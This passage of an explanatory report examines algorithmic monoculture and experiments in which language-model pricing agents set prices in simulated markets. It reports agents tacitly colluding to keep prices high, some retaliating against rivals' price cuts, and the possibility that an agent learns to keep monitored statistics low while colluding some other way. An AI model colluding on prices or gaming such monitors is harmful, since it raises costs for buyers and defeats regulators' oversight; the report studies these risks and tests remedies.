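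With *M* independent sellers, the price is at most about *M*/e^(*M*−1), which is 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five, whatever the remaining sellers do. This bound is a better theoretical argument for entry than the price-war model, provided some entrants do not adopt the same kind of agent. A regulator could also require a few existing sellers to price independently. Collina and colleagues suggest auditing the less profitable sellers as well as the market leaders.

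The price can still stay close to the monopoly level in two cases. This can happen if the most profitable seller is the one that switches, or, with any number of sellers, if the AI agents recognise the independent seller and form a new equilibrium around it. The second case is more worrying for markets like the four shops, where agents read recent prices every round and could adapt to a newcomer.

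### Why more agents do not average out shared errors

The usual argument for diversity is that independent mistakes cancel out. Suppose *N* agents each estimate the value of a company, and each estimate has an error with variance σ². Any two errors have correlation ρ, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. The variance of the sum consists of *N* individual variances and *N*(*N* − 1) terms for pairs of agents:

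*N*σ² + *N*(*N* − 1)ρσ².

To get the variance of the average, divide by *N*²:

(1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ².

Adding agents shrinks the left-hand term towards zero but does not change ρσ². With σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance of the average error for ten agents is 0.07 + 0.30 = 0.37. A thousand agents reduce it only to about 0.30, which three or four independent agents would match. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 helps far more, lowering the variance for ten agents to 0.19.

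*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to trading agents that run on language models and finds that their errors are positively correlated. A market with hundreds of trading firms could still misprice a share badly if their models tend to make the same mistake. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index would not reveal this, because it depends only on the firms' market shares.

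The variance of an average matters when many decisions feed into one result, such as a share price. A person who applies to four banks cares instead about the chance that all four wrongly refuse. If each bank's model wrongly rejects that person with probability 0.1 and the errors are independent, the chance is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If the banks share one model, the chance is 1 in 10.

According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), a developer can sometimes get the benefit of independent models from a single dataset by training several models on it with different random choices. This does not help if the data lack the relevant cases. Suppose one applicant in 1,000 belongs to a group that a model can learn to accept only by seeing an example. A dataset of 1,000 people has a 37% chance of containing nobody from the group, and every model trained on it may then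 reject the whole group. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4,600 people. A rule that requires several vendors would therefore achieve little if they all buy the same data.

### A better algorithm can lead to worse hiring

Shared software can do harm even if nothing unusual happens and the software is better than what it replaces. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates with either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that both can use. The algorithm is more accurate, but it gives both firms the same ranking, whereas the human evaluators make independent errors. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. Welfare is the total quality of the people hired.

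Take three candidates worth 2, 1 and 0. In one of the paper's ranking models, named after Mallows, a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for every pair it puts in the wrong order. Let this factor be 2 for the humans and 2.2 for the algorithm. The best candidate then comes top 57% of the time with a human and 60% of the time with the algorithm. The average results are:

| Both firms use | Value of the person hired first | Value of the person hired second | Total |
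|---|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 1.429 | 1.054 | 2.483 |
| The shared algorithm | 1.478 | 1.000 | 2.478 |

The algorithm improves the first hire but makes the second worse. If it wrongly ranks a weak candidate first, the firm that hires second has to take the next name from the same faulty list, whereas an independent evaluator would often have put the best remaining candidate first. Neither firm will switch back to its human evaluator on its own, because its rival would still have the better tool and its average hire would be worth 1.227 instead of 1.239. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey slower.

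Their theorem requires two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, the top candidate on either list must on average be better than the second on that list. The firm that hires second must also do better when its rival uses a less accurate ranking. If both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a somewhat more accurate algorithm that both firms will adopt even though this leaves them jointly worse off.

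The effect is usually small. In the paper's example with three firms and four candidates, each firm gets 0.551 with the algorithm and 0.552 without it. In another example, the loss is about 4%. Under one standard ranking model the effect disappears, and in a case with 15 candidates a firm does better by copying its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate independent one. If the algorithm is much better than the human evaluators, sharing it raises welfare.

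Later work on hiring is also fairly reassuring. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) bounds the welfare loss and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk in such markets. According to *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), welfare can improve drastically if firms respond strategically to a shared ranking instead of following it.

### A defence of monoculture

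Raghavan has since argued, with the philosopher Brian Hedden, that critics exaggerate the dangers (Hedden and Raghavan 2026, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*). They begin with the fear that a shared algorithm will shut the same people out everywhere. If there are 90 jobs and 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job under any system, and using a mixture of algorithms only changes which ten. A mixture does not even protect a candidate whom every algorithm ranks second, since each firm may hire a different favourite. A shared algorithm is more likely than a mixture to exclude an entire social group if every available algorithm has an extreme bias against some group, but if none has such a bias, only a mixture can exclude a whole group.

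This reply works for a fixed number of jobs but less well for loans, because a bank can lend to everyone who meets its standard. If four banks make independent errors, at least one may approve a good borrower whom all four would have rejected using the same model.

Hedden and Raghavan also consider whether a single algorithm invites gaming. It gives applicants one clear target, but a diverse system favours people who have the means to apply to more places.

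They take the loss of information more seriously and propose an ensemble, a single algorithm that averages the scores of many. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, the ensemble selected the best people because it used all the information in every decision. Separate algorithms came close behind, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worse. They admit that building an ensemble may be impractical, since somebody would have to reproduce every firm's data collection. An ensemble would also be a single system that could be attacked or break, which matters more for the stability of a market than for the average quality of new employees.

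Hedden and Raghavan find a fourth objection the most compelling: monoculture discourages exploration. Suppose doctors choosing between two treatments with unknown success rates always pick the one with the better record so far. If the better treatment has an unlucky start, everyone who sees that record abandons it, and no new evidence corrects the mistake. Separate groups with separate records are less likely to all make the same error. In simulations of 1,000 decisions, society identified the better option more often when the groups did not share their records. A shared algorithm could deliberately try uncertain options, but its users might not accept a worse recommendation today to benefit others later.

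So the case for requiring diversity depends on the harm. It is weak if the concern is the average quality of hiring, and stronger where many agents act on one price or where nobody would otherwise test a neglected option.

### When an error spreads through a network

Networks matter when one agent's mistake becomes another agent's input. Suppose an agent picks up a false claim and passes it to each of its contacts with probability β, and then someone permanently corrects the agent. Whether the claim dies out depends on β and on λ, the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, which has a 1 for each pair of linked agents and a 0 for every other pair.

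For a small network, λ is easy to find by hand. Each agent starts with a positive number, then replaces it with the sum of its contacts' numbers. If every number grows by the same factor, that factor is λ. In a ring of ten agents that all start with 1, each agent has two contacts, so every number becomes 2 and λ = 2. In a complete network of ten, each agent has nine contacts, so the same start gives λ = 9. In a star with nine leaves, the hub starts with 3 and each leaf with 1. The hub's number becomes 9 and each leaf's becomes 3, so λ = 3.

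The expected number of new cases shrinks if βλ is less than 1, so the safe limit for β is 1/λ:

| Network of ten agents | Links | λ | Safe if β is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 10 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Star | 9 | 3 | 0.33 |
| Complete | 45 | 9 | 0.11 |

At β = 0.2, the ring and the star are safe and the complete network is not. The star has fewer links than the ring, but its limit is lower because everything passes through its hub. A claim that starts at the hub reaches 2.8 agents on average, counting the hub, while one that starts at a leaf reaches 1.5. Checking what the hub passes on would stop a claim from spreading from one leaf to another.

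If an agent can stay infected for several rounds, the threshold applies to the ratio of the transmission rate to the recovery rate. *An Epidemic Threshold Set for Networks* (2026) gives this threshold as 1/λ. Prakash, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2010), in *Got the Flu (or Mumps)?*, prove that in a wide range of spreading models the network affects the threshold only through λ. They recommend protecting members where doing so reduces λ most. These are often hubs, but a member with few links can also matter if it connects two tightly knit groups.

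Draief, Ganesh and Massoulié prove in *Thresholds for virus spread on networks* that an outbreak below the threshold stays small relative to a large network. An outbreak above the threshold can also stay small. On a very long ring with β = 0.9, βλ is 1.8, yet a claim reaches only about 19 agents on average before it stops spreading in both directions. In a large complete network with the same βλ, an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 73% of all agents.

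Cutting links also makes it harder for agents to correct one another. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) calculate the trade-off between accuracy and the spread of errors in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, which also reports measurements of how errors spread between real agents. The calculation covers 32 agents that are each right 65% of the time. To be right 90% of the time by majority vote, an agent needs at least 16 contacts. At the paper's illustrative transmission rate, if agents adopt a third of the false claims they receive, errors die out as long as each agent has fewer than 25 contacts. If agents adopt two thirds, the limit falls to 12, so no network meets both requirements. The calculation assumes that the agents' errors are independent. If errors were correlated, extra contacts would improve accuracy less but still spread false claims.

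The threshold also changes if each agent has a fixed number of messages to divide among its contacts. Adding links then weakens each one, and Niu and colleagues prove that the threshold no longer depends on the network. A regulator might therefore achieve more by limiting how much an agent can send than how many contacts it has.

### Assumptions and testable predictions

None of these results is safe to apply without checking its assumptions, and each one makes a prediction that an experiment could contradict.

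| Model | Main assumptions | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Price war | Identical products; rivals see every cut and carry out the threat | More sellers and slower price changes make high prices harder to sustain |
| Collusion without threats | Two sellers; one learns while the other keeps a fixed price distribution | Prices stay high although no seller punishes a cut |
| Independent seller among agents | The agents do not adapt to the newcomer | One independent seller lowers the price, more so in larger markets |
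| Correlated errors | All pairs of agents have the same correlation; the harm depends on their average | Extra agents soon stop helping, while less correlated ones still help |
| Shared hiring algorithm | Firms agree on what makes a good candidate; human errors are independent | Sharing lowers total quality only if the algorithm is slightly better than the humans |
| Spreading threshold | Each link carries the same risk, however many links an agent has | Errors spread further as λ rises, unless agents have a fixed message budget |

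An experimenter can test whether the threat of a price war is keeping prices high by forcing one agent to cut its price for a single round. If it is, the other agents should respond with cuts of their own. If they carry on as before and prices stay high, banning retaliatory price cuts would not lower them.

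## Experiments with AI agents that set prices

Economists have tried the forced price cut on simple learning programs. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated a market of competing sellers that used Q-learning in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates the long-run profit from each price it could charge, given the prices in the previous round. With two sellers and 15 possible prices, the table has 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. The program usually picks the price with the highest estimate, sometimes tries another at random, and updates its estimates after every round.

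The pricing programs learned to charge well above the competitive price, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could not communicate. When one seller was forced to cut its price, the other cut its price too, and both later returned to the high price. Tran and Yu (2026) repeated the test in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* and found that the rival's cut was 1.3 times as large as the forced cut. The seller that cut first lost money, as the price-war model predicts.

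A shop seems unlikely to learn this way. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, point out that the programs needed about 1.5 million rounds to learn, or more than 4,000 years of daily prices. Trained programs that met a new rival still took roughly 40,000 rounds to return to high prices.

Language models are much faster than Q-learning. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, note that Q-learning is costly to train and easy for competitors to exploit, and ask whether models that firms can buy have the same weaknesses. They ran agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 in the two-seller market for 300 rounds. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit and gave it a record of recent rounds and its own short notes. Prices soon rose above the competitive level, though small changes to the wording of the instruction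 affected how far they rose.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with groups of agents that all ran on the company's Claude models. Anthropic found that the agents colluded, and warns that harmless quirks in single agents might add up to bad outcomes for the whole group. In a Chinese-language account of the report, *你的AI可能“抱团”骗你？*, 冷眸 (2026) adds that the agents kept prices high through public signals, without communicating directly. 冷眸 also stresses that agents sharing a model make very similar decisions. If that similarity keeps prices high, using a mixture of models should lower them.

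### Four models in one market

Lee tested this in the simulated market from the opening example, using the cheapest model from each of four providers: Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 nano and a "flash" model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Lee set each model's reasoning to the lowest level available. The experiment covered 11 types of market: four in which all the shops used the same model, six in which two shops used one model and two used another, and one with all four models. Lee ran each type 20 times, for 200 rounds each time, and measured the results over the last 50 rounds.

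The agents did not know how demand worked. In the simulation, a shop with price *p* has an appeal of exp((2 − *p*)/0.25). Its sales are its own appeal divided by the total appeal of all four shops plus 1, where the 1 stands for buying nothing. If all four shops charge 3.00, each sells only 0.017 units and earns 0.034 a round, less than the 0.082 it would earn under competition. The collusion index is then

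(0.034 − 0.082)/(0.201 − 0.082) ≈ −0.40.

A negative index can therefore mean that prices are so high that they hurt the sellers as well as the shoppers.

| Models used by the four shops | Collusion index | Average price | Runs near monopoly profit (of 20) | Runs in which prices settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini only | 0.72 | 2.29 | 16 | 19 |
| Claude only | 0.79 | 1.91 | 17 | 19 |
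| DeepSeek only | 0.24 | 1.51 | 5 | 14 |
| GPT only | −0.15 | 2.62 | 4 | 0 |
| Gemini and Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 19 | 20 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 | 14 |
| Claude and DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 5 | 16 |
| Gemini and GPT | 0.35 | 2.06 | 6 | 1 |
| Claude and GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 6 | 3 |
| GPT and DeepSeek | −0.11 | 1.55 | 4 | 2 |
| All four | 0.02 | 1.41 | 3 | 5 |

The choice of model made a large difference. Four Claude shops usually agreed on a price within 15 rounds and kept it. Four Gemini shops did much the same, but in 4 of the 20 runs they settled at 3.00, their starting price. In their notes, the shops called this a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each earned less than half of what it would have under competition. Half of the DeepSeek markets ended near the competitive price after a series of one-cent cuts. The GPT shops kept adjusting to one another and never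 settled, and their average price of 2.62 was well above the monopoly price.

Mixing models did not reliably help. The average index was 0.31 in the mixed markets and 0.40 in the single-model ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some mixtures were worse than either model alone. The market with Gemini and Claude reached 0.92, and its shoppers were no better off than under a monopoly.

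Lee explains the pattern by each model's opening price and when it stops changing its price. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run and Claude at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, and then both models almost stopped changing them. A market with two Gemini shops started higher and usually settled at a higher price. Adding Gemini to a DeepSeek market raised the index from 0.24 to 0.73. Claude started lower, and DeepSeek pulled it down further, because in the early rounds it answered almost two thirds of new undercuts with a cut of its own. Together they reached 0.33, compared with an average of 0.52 for the two models on their own.

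In the market with all four models, only one shop opened at 3.00. The others started lower on average, and the GPT shop kept changing its price, which disrupted the other shops' pricing. This was the only mixture that was significantly less collusive than the same models in single-model markets, with an index 0.38 below their average. The evidence is fairly weak, though. Lee made seven such comparisons, and after correction for that, the effect is still significant under one statistical test (*p* = 0.049) but not under another (*p* = 0.12). Measured over the last 100 rounds instead of 50, the index is 0.15.

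The four-model market was also the only mixture with a single Gemini shop, so the lower prices might come from having fewer Gemini shops, whatever models the others used. A market with one Gemini shop and three DeepSeek shops would help separate the two explanations, but Lee did not run one.

A regulator could raise prices by requiring shops to use different models without testing the models first. Suppose a rule let any one model run at most half the shops in a town. If all four shops had used DeepSeek and two switched to Gemini to comply, the average price would rise from 1.51 to 1.82. If those two switched to Claude instead, it would rise only to 1.56.

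### Why the price leader earns the least

The shops that held prices up were not the ones that gained most from it. In the markets shared by Gemini and DeepSeek, the Gemini shops charged 1.85 on average and the DeepSeek shops 1.79. At those prices, the demand formula gives each Gemini shop sales of 0.196 and each DeepSeek shop 0.250. Their profits are

0.85 × 0.196 ≈ 0.167 and 0.79 × 0.250 ≈ 0.197.

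DeepSeek earns six cents less on each sale but sells 27% more. It would have had little to gain without the Gemini shops, because when four DeepSeek shops competed only with each other, they mostly drove the price down.

A price leader could end this by matching the lower price, but Gemini seldom did. After the first 30 rounds, a Gemini shop that a rival had newly undercut lowered its own price in the next round only 22% of the time, compared with 18% for Claude and 31% for DeepSeek. The small price gap therefore lasted, and so did the profit gap. Economists had long before described the same arrangement among human firms, in which one firm keeps its price high and the others charge slightly less and take more of the customers.

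Across the six pairings, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT. Unlike the other models, GPT lost because of its timing. Its average price was close to its partner's, but it tended to be too high just after the partner cut its price and too low just after the partner raised it. In the four-model market, Claude's index was slightly higher than DeepSeek's, at 0.16 against 0.12, and Gemini was still third, at 0.09.

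This is awkward for conduct-based enforcement. An investigator looking for a culprit would find that the shop that led prices upwards profited least among the three collusive models, and that the shop that profited most charged less than its rivals. Neither shop broke a rule, and punishing the second would mean penalizing it for charging lower prices.

### Does anyone punish a price cut?

Lee recorded how shops reacted to undercutting as it happened, so something else in the market could explain their reactions. Tran and Yu address this by pausing a simulation with two sellers, duplicating it and forcing one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10%. Both versions then continue with the same random draws where the software allows, so any later difference between them comes mainly from the cut. If both sellers were charging 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, a rival that also drops to 1.63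 has matched the cut in full.

A seller that considers only the current round's profit will lower its price when a competitor does, by 29% to 44% of the competitor's cut in this market, so matching part of a cut does not prove punishment. Tran and Yu therefore call a response punishment only if it is larger than that and the cut is unprofitable for the competitor.

By this standard, only one of nine language models that set prices from a written instruction punished its rival. That model, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting, matched the rival's price cut in full. But it reached cartel-like prices in only 2 of 8 sessions, and its average profit was not clearly above the competitive level. A smaller OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, did not punish its rival at a similar setting, so more reasoning is not enough by itself to produce punishment.

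High prices often had a more mundane cause, as the models seemed to pick prices by how the numbers looked. If every amount in the market is multiplied by ten, the competitive and monopoly prices are too, so a seller that understands the market should keep its price at the same relative position between them. Under Tran and Yu's own instruction, multiplying by ten changed that position in six of seven cases. Some small models that Tran and Yu trained against copies of themselves learned to add 0.50 to their cost, which gives a price close to the competitive one when the cost is 1.00. They still added only 0.50 when every amount was ten times as large.

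The agents' notes were a poor guide to whether they would retaliate. GPT-5.2 mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses and did retaliate. Other models mentioned price wars in up to 16% of their responses but did not start any. Part of Fish and colleagues' evidence for punishment was that sellers' prices followed their rivals' earlier prices. Tran and Yu found the same correlation in an agent instructed to care only about the current round, and such an agent has no reason to punish anyone.

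AI agents that charge the same prices can respond to a price cut in opposite ways. Tran and Yu trained one group of small models against a rival that always copied their last price. These models learned that the rival would match any cut, so they kept prices high. A second group trained against a rival that frequently undercut them, and learned to match the undercutting. When the researchers paired models from each group with their own copies, the pairs from both groups charged about twice their cost and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But models from the first group ignored a 10% cut by their copy, so the cut was profitable. Models from the second group matched it, which made the cut unprofitable in four of nine training runs. Cuts of up to 5% were still profitable.

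The right remedy depends on whether the sellers retaliate against price cuts. Neither seller in the first pair would, so the 1 − 1/*n* condition does not apply to them. A new seller that undercuts them can keep the extra customers, so entry should work well, provided the newcomer does not use the same software. The second pair would soon match the newcomer's cuts. Banning that response would be risky, because matching a competitor's lower price is also how ordinary competition spreads a discount.

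### A written ban and automatic fines

An operator could tell the agents not to collude instead of changing who is in the market. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) compared a written prohibition with a system of automatic penalties. In their experiment, two firms choose how much of each of two products to make, and the price of each product falls as total output rises. The firms can collude by dividing the market, with each specialising in one product.

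For example, suppose Firm A can make the first product for 40 and the second for 50, while Firm B's costs are the reverse. The price of each product is 100 minus half its total output. Lin, Ojha and colleagues used these figures in the 2024 experiment that *Institutional AI* sets out to replicate. If both firms compete in both products, each price is about 63 and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm makes only the product it can make for 40, each price is 70 and each firm earns 1,800 a round, so buyers pay more even though the firms have made no agreement.

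Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran this market with GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in pairs of the same model and in mixed pairs. They ran it 90 times under each of three sets of rules. They graded collusion from 0 to 4 by how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level. A complete division of the market, as in the example, gets the top grade, "severe".

| Rules | Runs with severe collusion | Average grade |
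|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban in each agent's instructions | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Automatic warnings, fines and suspensions | 5.6% | 1.82 |

The written ban made no reliable difference. The average grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40 when both firms used Grok-4 Fast, but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 when both used GPT-5 Mini. Mixing models did not help here either. Without restrictions, mixed pairs averaged 3.22, slightly above the 2.98 for pairs of the same model.

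The automatic system has two parts, neither of which uses a language model. One checks each round's output for warning signs, such as firms moving in step or one firm dominating a product. The other applies penalties from a published chart, which the paper calls a governance graph. A firm can move from good standing to a warning, then a fine, and finally a suspension, which usually bars it from producing anything for five rounds. Fines start at 35% of the round's profit and rise to 75% and then 100%. The graph also sets out how a firm can return to good standing.

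The fines deter collusion if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. In the example, dividing the market earns each firm an extra 356 a round. The lowest fine would be 35% of 1,800, or 630. In a single round, this fine deters a firm if the chance of being caught is above 356/630, or about 56.5%.

It is debatable whether this counts as a structural remedy. The system is part of the market from the start, applies to everyone and needs no proof of agreement or intent. But it also identifies particular firms as probable rule-breakers and punishes them. Idowu and colleagues would call such penalties sanctions, because they follow the detection of collusion. The experiment supports this classification, since the system penalised somebody in 81 of the 90 runs and issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions. It is best understood as automated conduct enforcement, similar to a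 speed camera that triggers a fine regardless of why the driver was speeding.

Enforcing such thresholds would require a law against specialising too much or keeping prices too high, and existing law does not forbid the four shops from keeping prices too high. The thresholds were also based partly on the competitive outcome, which the researchers could calculate because they had written the demand formula. A real authority would have to estimate that outcome, and might fine a firm that dominates a product only because it can make the product more cheaply.

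The headline result may also overstate how well the system works, because the researchers measured collusion with the same kinds of statistics that triggered the fines. An agent could learn to keep those figures low and collude in some other way, a risk the paper acknowledges. Total profit fell by 16%, but the fines account for some of that, so it is unclear how much buyers gained. Idowu and colleagues warn that a developer can replace a penalised agent with a slightly altered version that has a clean record. Attaching the record to the firm, as this experiment does, would prevent this as long as the firm cannot easily re-register under a new name.

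### Changing how sales and training work

An online marketplace decides which sellers its customers see, so it can change sellers' incentives without accusing anyone. Rules that do this are structural remedies in the broad sense. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that steer customers to sellers that cut their prices. The simpler rule uses only current prices. Another also uses past prices, so the marketplace can keep rewarding a seller that cut first even if a rival then tries to win the customers back.

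Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tested both rules on two Q-learning sellers. The collusion index was 0.88 without intervention, 0.07 with the simple rule, and 0.04 with the rule that used past prices. They trained the sellers under each rule and then measured prices in an ordinary market without it, so the figures show whether sellers keep pricing competitively after the rule is removed. They don't measure how well the rules work while in force, which is what a marketplace operator would care about.

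The simple rule also produced uneven prices, despite its low index. One seller charged 1.45, slightly below the competitive price of 1.47, but the other charged 1.72. With the second rule, the prices were 1.52 and 1.57. Neither rule would be much use to the four shops unless their customers chose between them on a shared website or app. The owner of such a site might not want lower prices if it earned a percentage of every sale.

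Changing the format of an auction is a similar idea. In a first-price auction the winner pays its own bid, and in a second-price auction it pays the runner-up's bid. Sivachandran and Paleja cite work by Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), who disrupted collusion between learning programs in advertising auctions by switching from first-price to second-price. In a second-price auction, a bidder does best by bidding what the item is worth to it, whatever the others do, so the programs gain less by learning to bid low.

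But a second-price auction can help a cartel that plans ahead. Suppose an advertising slot is worth 1.00 to each of two bidders, and they agree that one will bid 1.00 and the other 0.10. The first wins and pays 0.10. The second cannot gain by breaking the agreement, because it would have to bid more than 1.00 to be sure of winning and would then pay the full 1.00. In a first-price auction with sealed bids, the first bidder would have to bid close to 0.10 to pay so little, and the second could secretly bid 0.15 and take the slot. Competition authorities often recommend sealed bids for this reason, according to Idowu and colleagues. So the better format depends on whether the bidders are simple learning programs or can plan and keep to an arrangement, as language models might.

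Sivachandran and Paleja's own method, CURB, changes how the sellers learn by penalizing a program for behaving differently after a rival cuts its price. Suppose a program always charges 1.90 after a high price, but after a cut it charges 1.50 in 80% of cases and 1.90 in the rest. The difference between the two patterns is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. CURB multiplies this difference by a chosen penalty strength and subtracts the result from the program's reward in every round. At a strength of 0.2, the deduction is 0.16, while full collusion in the two-seller market adds only about 0.11 a round to each seller's profit, so punishing rivals is no longer worthwhile.

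The experiments fit this arithmetic. A strength of 0.05 had almost no effect, 0.1 reduced collusion somewhat, and 0.2 brought the index to 0.003. With three sellers, the index came close to zero only at a strength of 0.5.

Even with the threat of retaliation removed, two programs that never react to each other might both keep charging the monopoly price. CURB therefore also feeds each program made-up experiences in which it cuts its price and nobody retaliates. The penalty alone reduced collusion only partly, and the made-up experiences alone hardly reduced it at all. The mathematical guarantee covers only the penalty, and only with two sellers.

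A regulator would find CURB hard to impose. The method requires access to the training of every seller's software, and a shop that buys a finished language model does not control how it was trained. The made-up experiences include the profit from a price cut, which the researchers could calculate exactly but a real seller could not. Owners might also object to software that must not react when a competitor undercuts it. The economist Joseph Harrington proposed a related rule in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2018), which would forbid programs that reward high prices and punish low ones. Most of the prompted language models that Tran and Yu tested would already comply with this rule, including some that charged far too much.

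### From simulated shops to real ones

In all these experiments, demand never changes, no seller runs out of stock and no new shop opens. The sellers see every rival's price at once, and no manager overrules the software. In most of the experiments, the sellers also have identical costs, which makes collusion easier. Luo and colleagues let simulated firms choose among trained strategies and ways of adapting them. With equal costs, every type of algorithm they tested could support a collusive outcome in which no firm could gain by changing its choice. With unequal costs, collusion between Q-learning programs fell sharply once firms chose their strategies sensibly. Collusion also weakened when the firms interacted for less time.

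Real firms also choose their software, whereas Lee assigned a model to each shop. In a market with two Gemini shops and two DeepSeek shops, the DeepSeek shops had an index of 0.87 and the Gemini shops 0.59, so a Gemini owner who compared profits would be tempted to switch to DeepSeek. If both Gemini owners switched, the index for all four shops would fall to 0.24. Letting shops choose their model might therefore undo some of the collusion. It could also increase collusion if vendors advertised software that avoids price wars and all the shops bought it.

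Some results may depend on details that regulators are unlikely to check. Lee's agents could charge from 0 to 5.00, and Claude opened at 2.50, exactly in the middle. It might have opened at a different price if the limit had been 8.00. Because the opening price affects where prices settle, changing the limit could alter the ranking of the models. Results can also vary from day to day. Ten runs with Gemini and GPT on 16 September 2026 had an average index of 0.05, and ten more the next day averaged 0.65.

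The use of cheap models is another reason for caution. In Lee's market, the prices set by GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning drifted without clear direction, while GPT-5.2 with a high reasoning setting matched price cuts in Tran and Yu's. A more capable model might notice that its rivals had stopped reacting and undercut them, or it might find a high price that all of them could sustain. Lee expects the ranking of models to go out of date but thinks the broader pattern, in which one model sets the price level and others profit from it, is more likely to last. That is plausible, but the pattern was observed in only one market with one set of instructions.

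The experiments are better at ruling out simple claims than at predicting prices. One mixture of models that raises prices is enough to refute the claim that diversity always lowers them. But no simulation can measure how much a family would save on fuel if a town's stations used different software or changed prices less often. That requires data from real customers, such as the records of German petrol stations before and after they adopted pricing software.

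## Experiments on whether different models fail differently

Mixing models did not reliably lower prices in Lee's experiment. But people who want several AI providers usually hope for another benefit, which is that one company's model might get a case right when another's gets it wrong. How often this happens depends on how independent the models' errors are. Researchers have tested that independence with simulated trading, exam questions, job applications and simple games.

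### Better models make more similar mistakes

Ross and colleagues asked seven language models how they would trade a share in 64 invented situations. The situations varied in how far the price was from the share's true value, how the price had moved recently, how volatile it was and what analysts thought. The researchers then subtracted the part of each model's trading explained by the gap between price and value. For example, if a model usually buys 10 shares when the price is $20 too low, but buys 14 in one situation with the same gap, the remainder is 4. If two models tend to have high remainders in the same situations, their behaviour is correlated.

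Among the 21 possible pairs of the seven models, pairs that scored higher on general tests of ability had more strongly correlated remainders. Sharing a provider made no significant difference (*p* = 0.39 with one test of ability and 0.28 with another). Averaging over any number of these models could reduce the variance of the remainder only from 0.021 to 0.010. Ross and colleagues conclude that using more providers does not address the main cause of the correlation.

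The paper's evidence about ability is stronger than its evidence about providers. It lists eight models for this experiment, two from each of four companies, but its figures cover only seven. Any seven of these models form 21 pairs, of which only three share a provider, so only a large provider effect would show up. The remainders also aren't necessarily mistakes, because two models that both sensibly buy less when analysts are pessimistic will have correlated remainders.

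Even if better models make more similar mistakes, a market that uses them may be safer, because the mistakes may also be smaller. Adding agents cannot remove the part of the error equal to the correlation times the variance. With a correlation of 0.2 and a variance of 1, that part is 0.20. Better models with a correlation of 0.5 would leave 0.25 if their variance was 0.5, but 0.15 if it was 0.3. Ross and colleagues give one figure for the whole panel, so it is unclear whether progress in AI raises or lowers this error.

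In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared far more models and did find an effect of the provider. One of their datasets contains the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. In a second dataset, with 349 open models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

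In the smaller dataset, accuracy mattered much more than the provider. Two models of average accuracy from different companies chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. For two models that are both one standard deviation more accurate than average, the regression gives

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 0.74.

Coming from the same company added only two percentage points. Among the open models, having the same company added about seven points, having the same base architecture added about eight, and higher accuracy in both models added five. So buying from a second company probably brings some independence, but how much depends on which models the buyer compares.

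Some of the agreement may come from the questions. If the official answer to a question is wrong, good models will agree on the right one and be scored as making the same mistake. Hard questions could have a similar effect if one wrong option is especially plausible. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested the effect of difficulty using 130 models from the same public leaderboard as the larger dataset. They compared each model with models of similar accuracy from other developers and found that mistakes became more similar as accuracy rose. Harder questions produced only slightly more similarity, so difficulty does not seem to explain the trend.

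Their measure, CAPA, corrects for the fact that accurate models often agree simply because both are right. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions and they would choose the same wrong answer on another 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 ≈ 1.3%, so they would agree on 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, their score is

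(0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) ≈ 0.42.

Independent models would score 0, and models that always choose the same answer would score 1. The full version also accounts for each model's confidence in each option.

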